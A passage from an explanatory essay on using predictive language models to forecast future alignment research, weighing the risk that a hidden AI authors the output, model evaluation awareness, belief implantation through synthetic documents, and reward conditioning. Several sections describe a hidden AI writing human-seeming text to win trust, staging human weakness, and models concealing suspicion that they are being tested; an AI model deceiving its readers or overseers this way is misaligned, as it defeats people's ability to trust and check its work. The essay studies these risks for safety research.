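The user could leave out the later newspapers. This keeps the risk from a hidden AI at 9%, but it brings back the yearly risk that somebody builds an AI. In 9,900 of the 10,000 human worlds, the ban fails at some point during those centuries. If an AI follows in all of them, a document from the end of the period has a human author in 100 of 11,000 cases, or about 1%. Leaving out the newspapers is therefore even worse than including them if the user wants a document from centuries ahead, but it makes sense for documents from the early years. If a ban has a 0.5% chance of failing each year,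 and so about a 1 in 100 chance of lasting nine centuries, a document from its twentieth year has a human author about 82% of the time.

Even the 91% may be too low, because if the ban fails and somebody builds an AI, that AI could make the ban still appear to work. If one in ten of those 9,900 worlds had such an AI, another 990 worlds would match the newspapers, and the chance of a human author would fall from 9% to about 5%.

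### How long human rules last

The history of constitutions gives a rough idea of whether 1 in 100 is reasonable. According to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half of national constitutions last longer than 19 years. The Comparative Constitutions Project counts more than 900 constitutions written in the two centuries before 2015, of which 14, or 1.5%, lasted more than a hundred years. (Many of the rest were too young to have reached that age.)

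If constitutions fail at a constant rate, a median life of 19 years means that about 3.6% fail each year. Their chance of surviving then falls to 1 in 100 after about 125 years, and to about 1 in 1,500 after 200 years. A constant rate probably overstates the risk for the oldest ones, since the constitutions of the United States, Norway and the Netherlands have all lasted more than 200 years. A ban could also survive a change of constitution. But an AI ban has to hold in every country that could build an AI, while a constitution has to last in only one. The figure of 1 in 100 for several centuries therefore looks too high.

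*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons why human regimes rarely last. Foreign powers intervene, leaders die and their successors want something else, new technologies favour new values, and people inside the state rebel. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was largely isolated, but the government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. An AI ban would face the same pressure if even one capable country stayed outside it.

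An institution run by AIs could avoid most of these problems. It could store exact copies of its goals in many places, correct errors in them, replace human officials and soldiers with loyal AIs, and watch everyone who might build a rival. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years if most of the world's powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Its examples include enforcing a ban on certain weapons.

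This claim is only that such institutions are possible, and the work makes no firm estimate of how likely they are. But it helps explain why a long ban is evidence for a hidden AI. Humans struggle to keep any rule in force for centuries, while a sufficiently capable AI could do it easily. Twenty centuries of successful enforcement should therefore raise the probability a predictor assigns to an AI having enforced the ban. Some signs of human weakness, like the violations in Jermyn's request, make the story more believable, though an AI trying to look human could stage those too.

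### Feeding research back in

A user might try to get a long period of research from several short ones. The predictor first writes research from five years in the future. The user then presents it as research that exists today and asks for another five years. No predicted world runs for more than five years, so the yearly risk stays low.

Hubinger and colleagues reject this because research that appears overnight makes the starting point too improbable. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a year's worth of progress suddenly appears, perhaps because some group had been working in secret. If the prior probability of a hidden AI is again 1 in 10,000, a hidden AI is behind the progress about 9% of the time. Each round adds more research that nobody had time to do. If the second year's worth also has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the combined probability is one in a million, and the chance that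 a hidden AI is responsible rises to 99%.

The user could instead give the research its proper date, labeling the first batch as from 2031 and asking for work from 2036. This is believable, but it continues the same world, so the yearly risk of advanced AI applies again. At 2% a year, ten consecutive five-year runs have the same 36% chance of staying AI-free as a single 50-year run.

The predictor can only get so suspicious. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to conclude eventually, and correctly, that a predictor like itself wrote the research. They don't find this reassuring, because the model may think that the most likely such predictor is misaligned. A model that recognises its own writing also has very little to guide it, since whatever it writes next is a correct prediction of what it would write next. Publishing the research in the real world and training a new model on it would not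 help either, because an AI would still have produced it.

This rules out most recursive schemes, which use the answers from some runs as the starting point for others. Some split a question into parts, give each part to a separate run and pass the answers on to later runs. In *amplification*, developers also train the model on the combined answers, which adds AI-written text to its training data. Hubinger and colleagues think some versions might be fixable but are generally pessimistic. They also worry that a model in such a chain might choose its early answers to make the later ones easier to predict.

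Another version lets the predicted researchers use predictors of their own. A commenter under *Conditioning Generative Models* suggested this to avoid asking for such long periods and such unlikely worlds. Jermyn replied that in a world with enough computing power for this, somebody less careful can also build an unsafe AI, so it would be better if the powerful chips didn't exist.

The user can still use each answer to choose the next question. This saves the predicted researchers from some dead ends, but they have to redo any work the next step depends on. Lucassen and Hubinger leave open whether anyone can link runs without the risk growing rapidly. In the meantime, they suggest dividing long tasks so that each run does as much work as possible before the chance of a new AI becomes serious.

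### Five years, fifty years or a thousand

The table combines the two risks to give the chance of a human author for three kinds of request. The prior for a hidden AI is again 1 in 10,000, and the natural probabilities and yearly risks are invented. Any AI that arises during the predicted years is assumed to write the document.

| Condition | Natural probability | Yearly risk | 5 years | 50 years | 1,000 years |
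|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% | 90% | 36% | almost 0% |
| Export ban on chip designs | 1 in 10 | 1% | 95% | 60% | almost 0% |
| Strict worldwide ban | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 89% | 71% | 0.6% |

For a five-year request, the strict ban is slightly worse than no condition, because it adds a 9% risk of a hidden AI to remove a yearly risk that has had little time to build up. For 50 years, it is clearly the best of the three. A more cautious user should therefore choose a milder condition. A user who insists on a 90% chance of a human author can ask for about five years with no condition, ten with the export ban and only two with the strict ban. If the user accepts 70%, these become about 18, 35 and 52 years.

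The likely gain depends on how much serial work alignment needs. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of solving it within five years, a 60% chance within 50 years, and a 95% chance within 1,000 years. Under the strict ban, the chance that the document has a human author and contains a solution is then about 9% if we ask for five years, 42% for 50 years, and 0.6% for 1,000 years.

On these figures, the 50-year request is by far the most likely to succeed, but it also has a 29% chance of returning an AI's text, compared with 11% for the five-year request. Most five-year requests fail harmlessly, returning unfinished human research that may still be useful. Someone who expects an AI's text to be fatal could reasonably prefer five years, or ask for ten or twenty.

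The thousand-year request is hard for anyone to justify. Asking for 1,000 years instead of 50 raises the chance of a solution from 60% to 95%, so even if the extra 950 years were perfectly safe, the chance of success would rise by little more than half. For the longer request to be more likely to succeed, the yearly risk under the ban would have to fall from 0.5% to just under 0.05%, about one seventy-fifth of the rate at which constitutions fail.

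## Whether a language model can follow research beyond its training data

A request for a document from decades ahead can be safe and still fail, because the predictor may be unable to work out what the document contains. Suppose someone had trained a predictor on everything people wrote before 1800 and asked it for a university textbook on linear algebra from 1950. (Linear algebra is largely the mathematics of matrices, which are tables of numbers with their own rules for multiplication.) Mathematicians would have had 150 years to invent matrices and eigenvectors and work out how they relate, but the predictor would have to do this itself to write the book. If it couldn't, it would probably write something that resembled a modern textbook but contained the mathematics of 1800.

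An alignment textbook written after centuries of work, like the one Jermyn requests from the year 4000, would probably depend on many concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

### Learning with fixed weights

In March 2026, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that today's language models can't follow research that far. A model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally freeze them once training ends. People keep learning, and a month of studying a new subject changes a person's brain. Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating a person before that month and a person after it, but not the learning in between, and certainly not well enough to continue into a field that doesn't exist yet.

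Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the video game Breakout. It begins with random moves and keeps adjusting its weights until it plays well. Suppose developers train a language model to predict the program's moves over a million steps, freeze the model, and let it continue the sequence. Byrnes expects that the model would not keep improving over another ten million moves as the original program would, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the program's weights without changing its own. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, since it could consider every possible program, including the one that made the moves. For real models, Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm ends up doing is to run it.

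Byrnes applies this to research with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, train the model, and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject any further. A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of *layers*, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have worked out. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first, so the model runs out of layers before it has built up the subject. For the next token it starts again from the first layer, and the textbook is as unfamiliar as before. A human student would need weeks or months with the same books, but would understand more each week.

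Nobody has run this experiment. The model in it would start with a finished textbook, which a predictor of future research would have to write. If Byrnes is right that a model couldn't learn the subject from the book, writing the book should be even harder.

Byrnes accepts that a model might reproduce what a group of geniuses would do in one minute, since people can't learn much in a minute, and tells readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or could never become superintelligent. Byrnes objects that developers treat continual learning as a matter of longer prompts and better notes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, also describe the field as mostly treating the problem as prompt management.

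### Written reasoning, notes and new weights

Several readers replied that a model can write out its reasoning. Each token comes from the top layer and goes back in at the bottom, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to a million layers of calculation in sequence. One reader suggested that a model could write itself a good explanation of a matrix, which its early layers could then use quickly. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that a model that can't understand them wouldn't understand its own notes either.

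The reader thought reinforcement learning might get around this by training a model to write explanations that work well for it, notice when one has failed, and try another. This may work for subjects of modest size, but each step still passes on only one token, which carries much less information than a change to the weights.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches how such training might work. After a task, the model writes short notes that it will always see and longer documents that it can look up. A fresh copy then uses them on other tasks, and training rewards the combined performance, minus a penalty for long notes. In the post's example, a model can read a million tokens at once, needs half of that for its current task, and adds 10,000 tokens of notes a day. It runs out of room after 50 days, by which time a new model may be able to compress the notes. The post reports no test of the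 idea, and real gains in intelligence would, by its account, still come only with each new model. Notes like these seem better suited to learning a company's practices than to starting a new field of science.

A user who wants a predictor to reason in writing can ask for the predicted researchers' notebooks and papers in chronological order before asking for the textbook. Each concept would then be written down before a later paper used it. There would still be a risk each year that somebody in the predicted world builds an AI, and more and more of the text the predictor was continuing would be its own.

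The user could also train the predictor on each batch of predicted research before asking for the next. This answers Byrnes most directly, because the training would change the weights. Such training may also become easier. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as seeing some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", and reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. But Hubinger and colleagues reject this kind of scheme because it puts AI-written text into the training data. Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of models could add useful new concepts to their own weights, though when a reader challenged this, Byrnes left the question for time to settle.

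Another reply is that much useful research needs few new concepts. One reader thought that AI research could make a lot of progress with existing ideas from statistics and computer science. Some alignment research is probably like this too. But the main reason to ask for fifty years instead of five was that the field might need new concepts, so this reply mostly supports asking for shorter periods.

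### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes cited mathematicians' impression that models had not been producing useful new concepts. Later that year, models helped produce results that were not in any training data. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. AI also contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion that breaks down in finite time.

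These results are weaker evidence about new concepts. A counterexample is a new object, but mathematicians can describe it in terms they already have. The Riemann proof may contain valuable new ideas, but it is hard to tell. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A predicted textbook would have to explain its ideas to human readers.

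The proof's length counts against part of Byrnes's argument. Seventeen million lines must include many new intermediate results that later steps relied on. If Claude's weights stayed fixed during the work, it was building on material that existed only in files. However, a proof checker, which most alignment research lacks, makes this much easier, because a later step can use an earlier result without anyone understanding why it is true.

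The systems behind these results were rewarded in training for correct answers as well as for prediction. Their success shows that language models can work out a great deal that nobody knew, but a model trained only to predict might do much worse. The extra training may also mean that a model is no longer a predictor.

### Guessing how experiments come out

The predicted researchers can run experiments, but a predictor writing a paper dated 2031 gets no feedback and has to guess the results. Models do very well when they can see the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems. The participants proposed experiments, and a separate AI ran them and reported back. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But it saw the result of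 each experiment before choosing the next, and Jaffe and Sherburn had picked tasks with quick feedback.

How well models predict results depends on the field. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when its training data ended. In neuroscience, models predicted study outcomes correctly 81% of the time and human experts 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

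Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested something closer to alignment research. Their system had to predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was close to chance until they trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs. It then got 77% right on pairs with at least one idea from after its cutoff date. On 45 of the pairs it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. It also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, whose results could not have been in its training data.

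The natural sciences look harder. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, collected 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models predicted 14% to 26% of the outcomes correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts knew when to trust themselves: their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. (The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may do better.)

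These are all single steps, and errors build up over a long chain. If each project depends on the outcome of the one before, a predictor that is right 77% of the time gets ten outcomes in a row right about 7% of the time. A predictor that is right 63.6% of the time does so about 1% of the time. The predicted researchers could spend decades building on a result that a real experiment would have ruled out. A user can check a theoretical argument on paper, but should actually run any predicted experiment before relying on its result.

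### Discoveries after the cutoff date

Models can also make some discoveries that date from after their training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's cutoff date. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

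The number of things that appear only once in a sample can be used to estimate how much the sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more they haven't seen. Similarly, the more facts appear only once in a model's data, the more probability the model should give to statements it has never seen. Some of these statements will be true and others false. If a fraction γ of the probability that the model gives to plausible new statements falls on true ones, the expected ratio of discoveries to errors is γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 there is one expected error for each discovery, and at γ = 0.1 there are nine.

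These discoveries combine familiar parts in new ways, and a chemist could read one of the formulas immediately. They support the view that models can do useful research with existing concepts, but don't show that a model can invent the concepts for a new field. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) introduces a task called *insight anticipation*, in which a model receives the papers that a later paper builds on and has to predict the later paper's main insight. Results on this task have the same limitation, because somebody has already used hindsight to choose the right papers for the model.

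Hindsight can also make models look better at judging theories than they are. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-parameter model could identify which of two candidates was a reinterpretation of an earlier theory, as Einstein's relativity was of Lorentz's. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48%, about chance, when the researchers disguised them. The test covered only five episodes and a fairly small model. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that research agents also struggled with problems from papers published after their training cutoff dates.

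One way to avoid hindsight is to train a model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931 in *Introducing talkie*. They measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This may mean that old text helps little in predicting particular events more than a few decades ahead.

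They also ran something close to Byrnes's linear algebra experiment. Their models' training data contained nothing about digital computers, but the models received a few example programs in Python and had to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, and larger models did slightly better. But every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. This is about what Byrnes would expect, though a critic of his view could point out that larger models did better.

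Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. If the model failed, the reason might be that there is so little old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the models of 2026. A success would also be hard to interpret if later text had slipped into the training data. Levine and colleagues' model had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks, using questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff date suggests that the model was trained on later text.

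### The computing cost of long predictions

Even a predictor that could invent the right concepts might need too much computing power to do so. In a comment on *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, a reader doubted that anyone would have a model able to simulate 1,000 years of alternative history before someone built a dangerous AI. Jermyn wasn't sure, but expected the required computing power to grow more slowly than the number of years. A model that works through history step by step needs twice as much for twice as many years, but one that finds shortcuts needs less. Jermyn also thought that good results from short predictions could justify using more computing power on longer ones.

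A model can use shortcuts to predict much of history. For example, it can predict that a ban on AI will still be in force in twenty years without tracking what every inspector does. Shortcuts are less useful for predicting research, because they leave out the details the user wants. If there were an easy way to tell what a field will have concluded in fifty years, its researchers would already be using it.

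A predictor that is much better at research than the people it predicts could still save a lot of work. It could solve the problem itself, skip their dead ends, and then judge how much of the solution they would have found. An AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, without having to repeat all those years of human work. But a predictor this capable may already be past the stage at which Hubinger and colleagues hoped to use it.

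Without shortcuts, the cost depends on whether the predicted researchers' thinking can be put into words. Suppose one researcher's thinking over a year takes ten million tokens, and a million tokens cost $10. A thousand researchers working for 50 years would then cost $5 million, which is easily affordable, and a million researchers working for 2,000 years would cost $200 billion. But these invented figures assume that a model can understand and use everything it has written so far, which Byrnes denies. If each new set of concepts has to go into the weights, the user also has to pay for repeated training.

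## Noticing that the model no longer believes the request, and where to stop

A predictor that could follow fifty years of research might still return something else, because it may not believe the request. Here, "believe" means only that the model continues the text as if the observations were genuine. Suppose a user supplies ten years of newspapers about a ban on AI, followed by the title of a survey paper. Real journalists are only one possible source of such text. If the model assigns a higher probability to another source, it continues the text as that source would.

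### What the model may conclude instead

Most of the conclusions in this table come from Hubinger and colleagues. The middle column lists the sign that each conclusion would probably leave in the output.

| What the model concludes | Likely sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The text is fiction or a joke | A plot, a punchline, vague technical passages | Wasted output |
| The scene comes from a film or simulation, because details contradict each other | Events that make sense only in a story | Wasted output |
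| A user wrote the text as a prompt | More instructions or more newspapers, but no paper | Wasted output |
| The model wrote the text itself | Repetition or drift | Usually wasted, but hard to predict |
| The authors only claim success | A confident introduction with no working method | Wasted, and harmful if someone trusts it |
| An ordinary AI wrote the text | Perhaps a credit to an AI | Depends on the AI |
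| A hidden AI wrote the text | Possibly none | Dangerous |

Fiction is often a good explanation for an implausible prompt. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' Day post. They suggest adding observations that a joke would not produce, such as detailed technical reviews and copies of the post from several days. These additions lower the natural probability only slightly, because a real textbook that important would have reviews. Developers could also label all training text with its date and web address, so that a user can specify the source.

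It is harder to stop the model from recognising that the text is a prompt, because it is one. One approach is to make the invented newspapers convincing enough to pass as real. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a second model to reject unconvincing documents, but doubt that this would work, because some things are easier to check than to fake. Recent results support this doubt. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of texts written entirely by an AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. A strong model would therefore probably notice if an AI had written the newspapers.

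Writing the articles by hand may not help much. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by active Reddit users from the text alone. If the user has published a lot online, a model like this might recognise that the same person wrote articles attributed to ten different journalists.

The other approach is to accept that the model recognises it is reading a prompt, and hope that it still predicts what would follow if the observations were real. Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible but uncertain. They expect AI companies to work on it anyway, because customers have no use for a model that only extends their prompts.

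Nobody has the same commercial reason to fix the dangerous case, and the user may not notice it, because a hidden AI that wants readers to trust its text will write what an able human would write. If the risk of a hidden AI is 9% before the user reads the output, it is still about 9% after the user reads what looks like good human research. Discarding the obvious failures makes the remaining texts riskier on average. Suppose 60% of outputs are fiction, 36% are human research and 4% come from a hidden AI. Once the user discards the fiction, a hidden AI wrote 10% of what is left.

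A weak predictor might imitate such an AI badly and leave clues. Hubinger and colleagues say these clues could serve as an early warning, but that deliberately trying to produce one would be very risky.

### The GPT-3.5 trials

Hubinger and colleagues tried a few prompts on versions of GPT-3.5 at temperature zero. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model replied that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation), the model wrote an introduction saying that the report "presents a full solution", followed by an outline.

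The added words changed who the author appeared to be, and the new author made a bolder claim. But the sample contains no solution, so that author may only be claiming success. Hubinger and colleagues say they can't tell whether the sample was the model's best attempt.

In another trial, an earlier version of the model received the heading "The future of AI". It wrote several bland paragraphs about jobs and society, then ended by crediting the article to "an AI writer". When the researchers asked for the author's name right after the heading, it answered "Sophia". They suggest that the model may have come to treat its own text as AI-written as the article went on. Alternatively, a line naming the author at the end of an article may simply be more common when the author is an AI. (Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot, so even the first answer is ambiguous.)

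These samples show that such readings can occur, but not how often. Each was the researchers' first attempt, which rules out picking the most striking of many. But sampling at temperature zero shows only the most likely continuation at each step, so a model that assigned a 51% probability to an AI author could give the same answer as one that assigned 99%. Both versions had also been trained on more than prediction, which may have made them more likely to mention AI. When the researchers repeated the essay prompt later, they got different text. They had already dropped another example, which added a future date, because further tests left them unsure that the effect was real. A better test would take hundreds of samples at normal temperature, with and without a change to one phrase, and compare how often each kind of author appears.

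The same researchers also ran a slightly broader check, asking the model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted reports of American midterm elections in years that had none, and of snow in New York in July. A model this weak might doubt a careful request because of its date and miss an obvious mistake in another.

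### Signs of disbelief in newer models

Gemini 3, a Google model from late 2025, doubted accurate evidence of the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) describes a test in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed it this evidence while it had no internet access. Its training data ended in 2024, and it accused Karpathy of trickery until it could look the date up.

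*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, shows how little of a model's disbelief may reach the user. The post quotes Gemini's written reasoning as it answers questions about current events. When Gemini is given genuine search results, its reasoning considers whether they are satire, an alternate reality, a simulation or a test of how it handles future information. It then nearly always gives a reasonable answer. Asked who leads the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth after its reasoning had judged the news reports suspicious, so anyone who saw only the answer would have thought it accepted them.

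A model may not write down its suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to separate test questions from ordinary users' messages. The classifiers worked on every model, including models with no training beyond prediction. But when the models answered 1,000 test questions designed to reveal dishonesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers didn't mention being in a test. The classifiers may have partly picked up differences in style or subject between the two kinds of text, so they don't prove that the models had concluded anything.

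Telling a model that a situation is real doesn't make it certain of that either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were serving real users still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were in a test. Models told nothing about the situation gave similar or higher probabilities.

But a model can work out a claim's consequences without accepting it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a Llama model accept 24 false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. They had Claude write 20 persuasive instructions for a claim and used the most effective one. The model then applied the claims in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. But it often gave them up when another model argued against them, and its internal activity still represented them as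 false.

That may be good enough for a request, since a predictor can represent the newspapers as invented and still work out what would happen if they were true. Persuasion worked much less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. It is probably harder to persuade a model that the last ten years went differently than to persuade it of the claims about cakes, but easier than to persuade it of the claim about gravity.

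Slocum and colleagues got more lasting results by training the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated a claim as true. The model then usually defended the claim in an argument. When trained on the false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. A user could train a predictor on the invented newspapers in the same way. But an AI would probably have to write that many, so the training would also teach the predictor that AIs write newspapers, which is the opposite of what the request needs.

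All of these models, except for some in the classifier study, had training beyond prediction. Their suspicions may come partly from that training, and a pure predictor might react differently. Hubinger and colleagues proposed more direct tests. One would tell a model that somebody has built a very advanced technology and measure whether it predicts that humans or AIs built it. Another would compare the model's predictions after increasingly strange statements, from a fall in chip production to all AIs suddenly melting.

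### Where to stop

Since the user may not notice when the author has changed, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the user list requests from most to least likely, measure the quality of the output from each, and stop when quality stops improving. Here is an example with invented scores and a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 for a hidden AI, with the chance of a hidden AI calculated as before.

| Added observation | Natural probability | Chance of a hidden AI | Quality score |
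|---|---|---|---|
| None, just a paper from next year | 1 | 0.1% | 40 |
| Funding for the field has risen sharply | 1 in 10 | 1% | 55 |
| Leading mathematicians have joined the field | 1 in 100 | 9% | 63 |
| They have solved its central problem | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 63 |

The final request raises the risk by 41 percentage points without improving the work. The model had already reached its limit when predicting the leading mathematicians, so it couldn't write the stronger solution that the final request described. It would still predict that an AI was the likelier author, because that prediction depends on what the user asked for, even if the model can't produce it.

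Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking a model for exactly the most a user can get from it at each stage of its development, a limit they call the *capability elicitation frontier*. Asking for less leaves some of the model's ability unused, while asking for more adds risk without any benefit. The frontier moves as models improve, so the user has to repeat the measurements for every new model.

This doesn't show whether the frontier is safe. In the table, the request that brings in leading mathematicians gives the best score at the lowest available risk, but many users would refuse a 9% risk and accept a score of 55 instead.

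The user also has to go past the frontier to find it, because they learn that quality has stopped improving only after running a request that was too strong. Smaller steps reduce the risk this adds. Suppose quality stops improving at a natural probability of 1 in 64. A user who makes each request ten times less likely than the last has to run a request at 1 in 1,000 to find out, for a total risk of about 55% if the risks are independent. A user who halves the probability each time can stop at 1 in 128, for a total risk of about 22%, despite running twice as many requests.

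A more serious problem appears when the predictor is more capable than any human. Its ability then no longer limits the output, so quality can keep rising after it starts predicting an AI author instead of a human one. A user following the rule of asking for better work until quality stops rising would continue just as the requests became dangerous. The rule works for models below top human level, where asking for more eventually stops helping. For stronger models, the user needs a separate limit on how unlikely a request may be.

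### Measuring quality and probability

The rule also needs a reliable quality score, which alignment research doesn't have. Hubinger argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that people can check current models' work by reading it, but won't have that ground truth for systems smarter than humans. A reader's score for predicted research may mostly reflect its confidence and style, so adding "ARC Technical Report" could raise the score without improving the content.

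Random variation makes things worse because the user needs more samples to detect an improvement. If scores for outputs of the same request have a standard deviation of 15 points, the user needs at least 200 samples of each request to reliably detect a 3-point improvement. If each sample has a 1% chance of coming from a hidden AI, the chance that at least one of 200 does is about 87%. A computer could score the samples without anyone reading them, but only on tasks with answers it can check, such as mathematics. Improvement on those tasks may not carry over to alignment research.

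Scoring each answer separately can also miss a fault in the whole set. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes models that, after reinforcement learning, repeatedly produce nearly the same answer. Each answer scores well, so only a measure of variety reveals the problem. A user who averaged the scores of 200 papers could miss that the papers were nearly identical.

Hubinger and colleagues hope to get the model's own probabilities, at least for future events. The simplest way is to ask, but a predictor's answer is a prediction of what somebody would write in reply. The user can test the answers on ordinary events by checking whether those given a 10% probability happen about a tenth of the time. This is much harder for rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes thousands of comparable cases, and there are no known cases of a hidden AI.

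Asking who wrote the output has a different drawback, because an AI did write it. A good detector should therefore answer "an AI" unless the imitation of human writing is almost perfect. The answer depends on how well the predictor imitates people and is only weak evidence of whom it was imitating.

The user could instead look at the probabilities the model gives to "AI" and "human" as the next word. *Represented but misread* (2026) did something similar with German chat messages, news articles and textbook summaries. The models' internal activity contained information that separated the human texts from the AI ones, but their answers didn't reflect it, and several models tended to favor the wrong label. The strong models that Desai and colleagues tested were much better at telling the two apart, though they also had longer texts.

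The probability a model gives to a whole text can mislead too. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), one small model gave a higher probability to human summaries of news articles than to its own, even though its internal activity clearly separated the two. A classifier that reads internal activity may therefore be the best option, but it needs training examples. There are no examples of text by a hidden AI, and the German study found that features marking AI text in one collection could mark human text in another.

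Labels in the training data might help detect some of the other misreadings. If developers insert each document's date and web address at random points in its text, a user can prompt for the label partway through an output and see which date and address the model predicts. An address from a fiction site or a collection of prompts would be a clear warning. But the label would look right if the author were a hidden AI, because it would publish under a human name on the website the user asked for.

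### When training makes the request

Developers can make a request without writing a prompt. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of texts that score well, and many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

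where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible result gives each text x a probability proportional to

original probability of x × e^(reward of x / β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A reward for excellent work is therefore similar to a prompt stating that the work is excellent, and a smaller β makes that evidence stronger.

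Suppose that before training, the predicted author is an ordinary researcher 98.9% of the time, an excellent human 1% of the time and an AI 0.1% of the time, and that their texts earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

| Training | Ordinary researcher | Excellent human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| β = 1 | 97% | 3% | 0.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 89% | 7% | 5% |
| β = 0.2 | 4% | 6% | 90% |
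| β = 0.2, reward capped at 1 | 38% | 57% | 6% |

Training with a weak penalty and no cap on the reward in effect means asking for an AI author. Nobody chose a request with a known natural probability, so the user has no warning that the author has changed from a human to an AI. Capping the reward at the level of excellent human work keeps the AI ten times less likely than the excellent human, whatever β is. Hubinger and colleagues recommend a limited reward for much the same reason.

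Korbak and colleagues show that, without any penalty, the ideal result puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. This is no longer conditioning, because it discards the original model's estimates of how plausible each text is.

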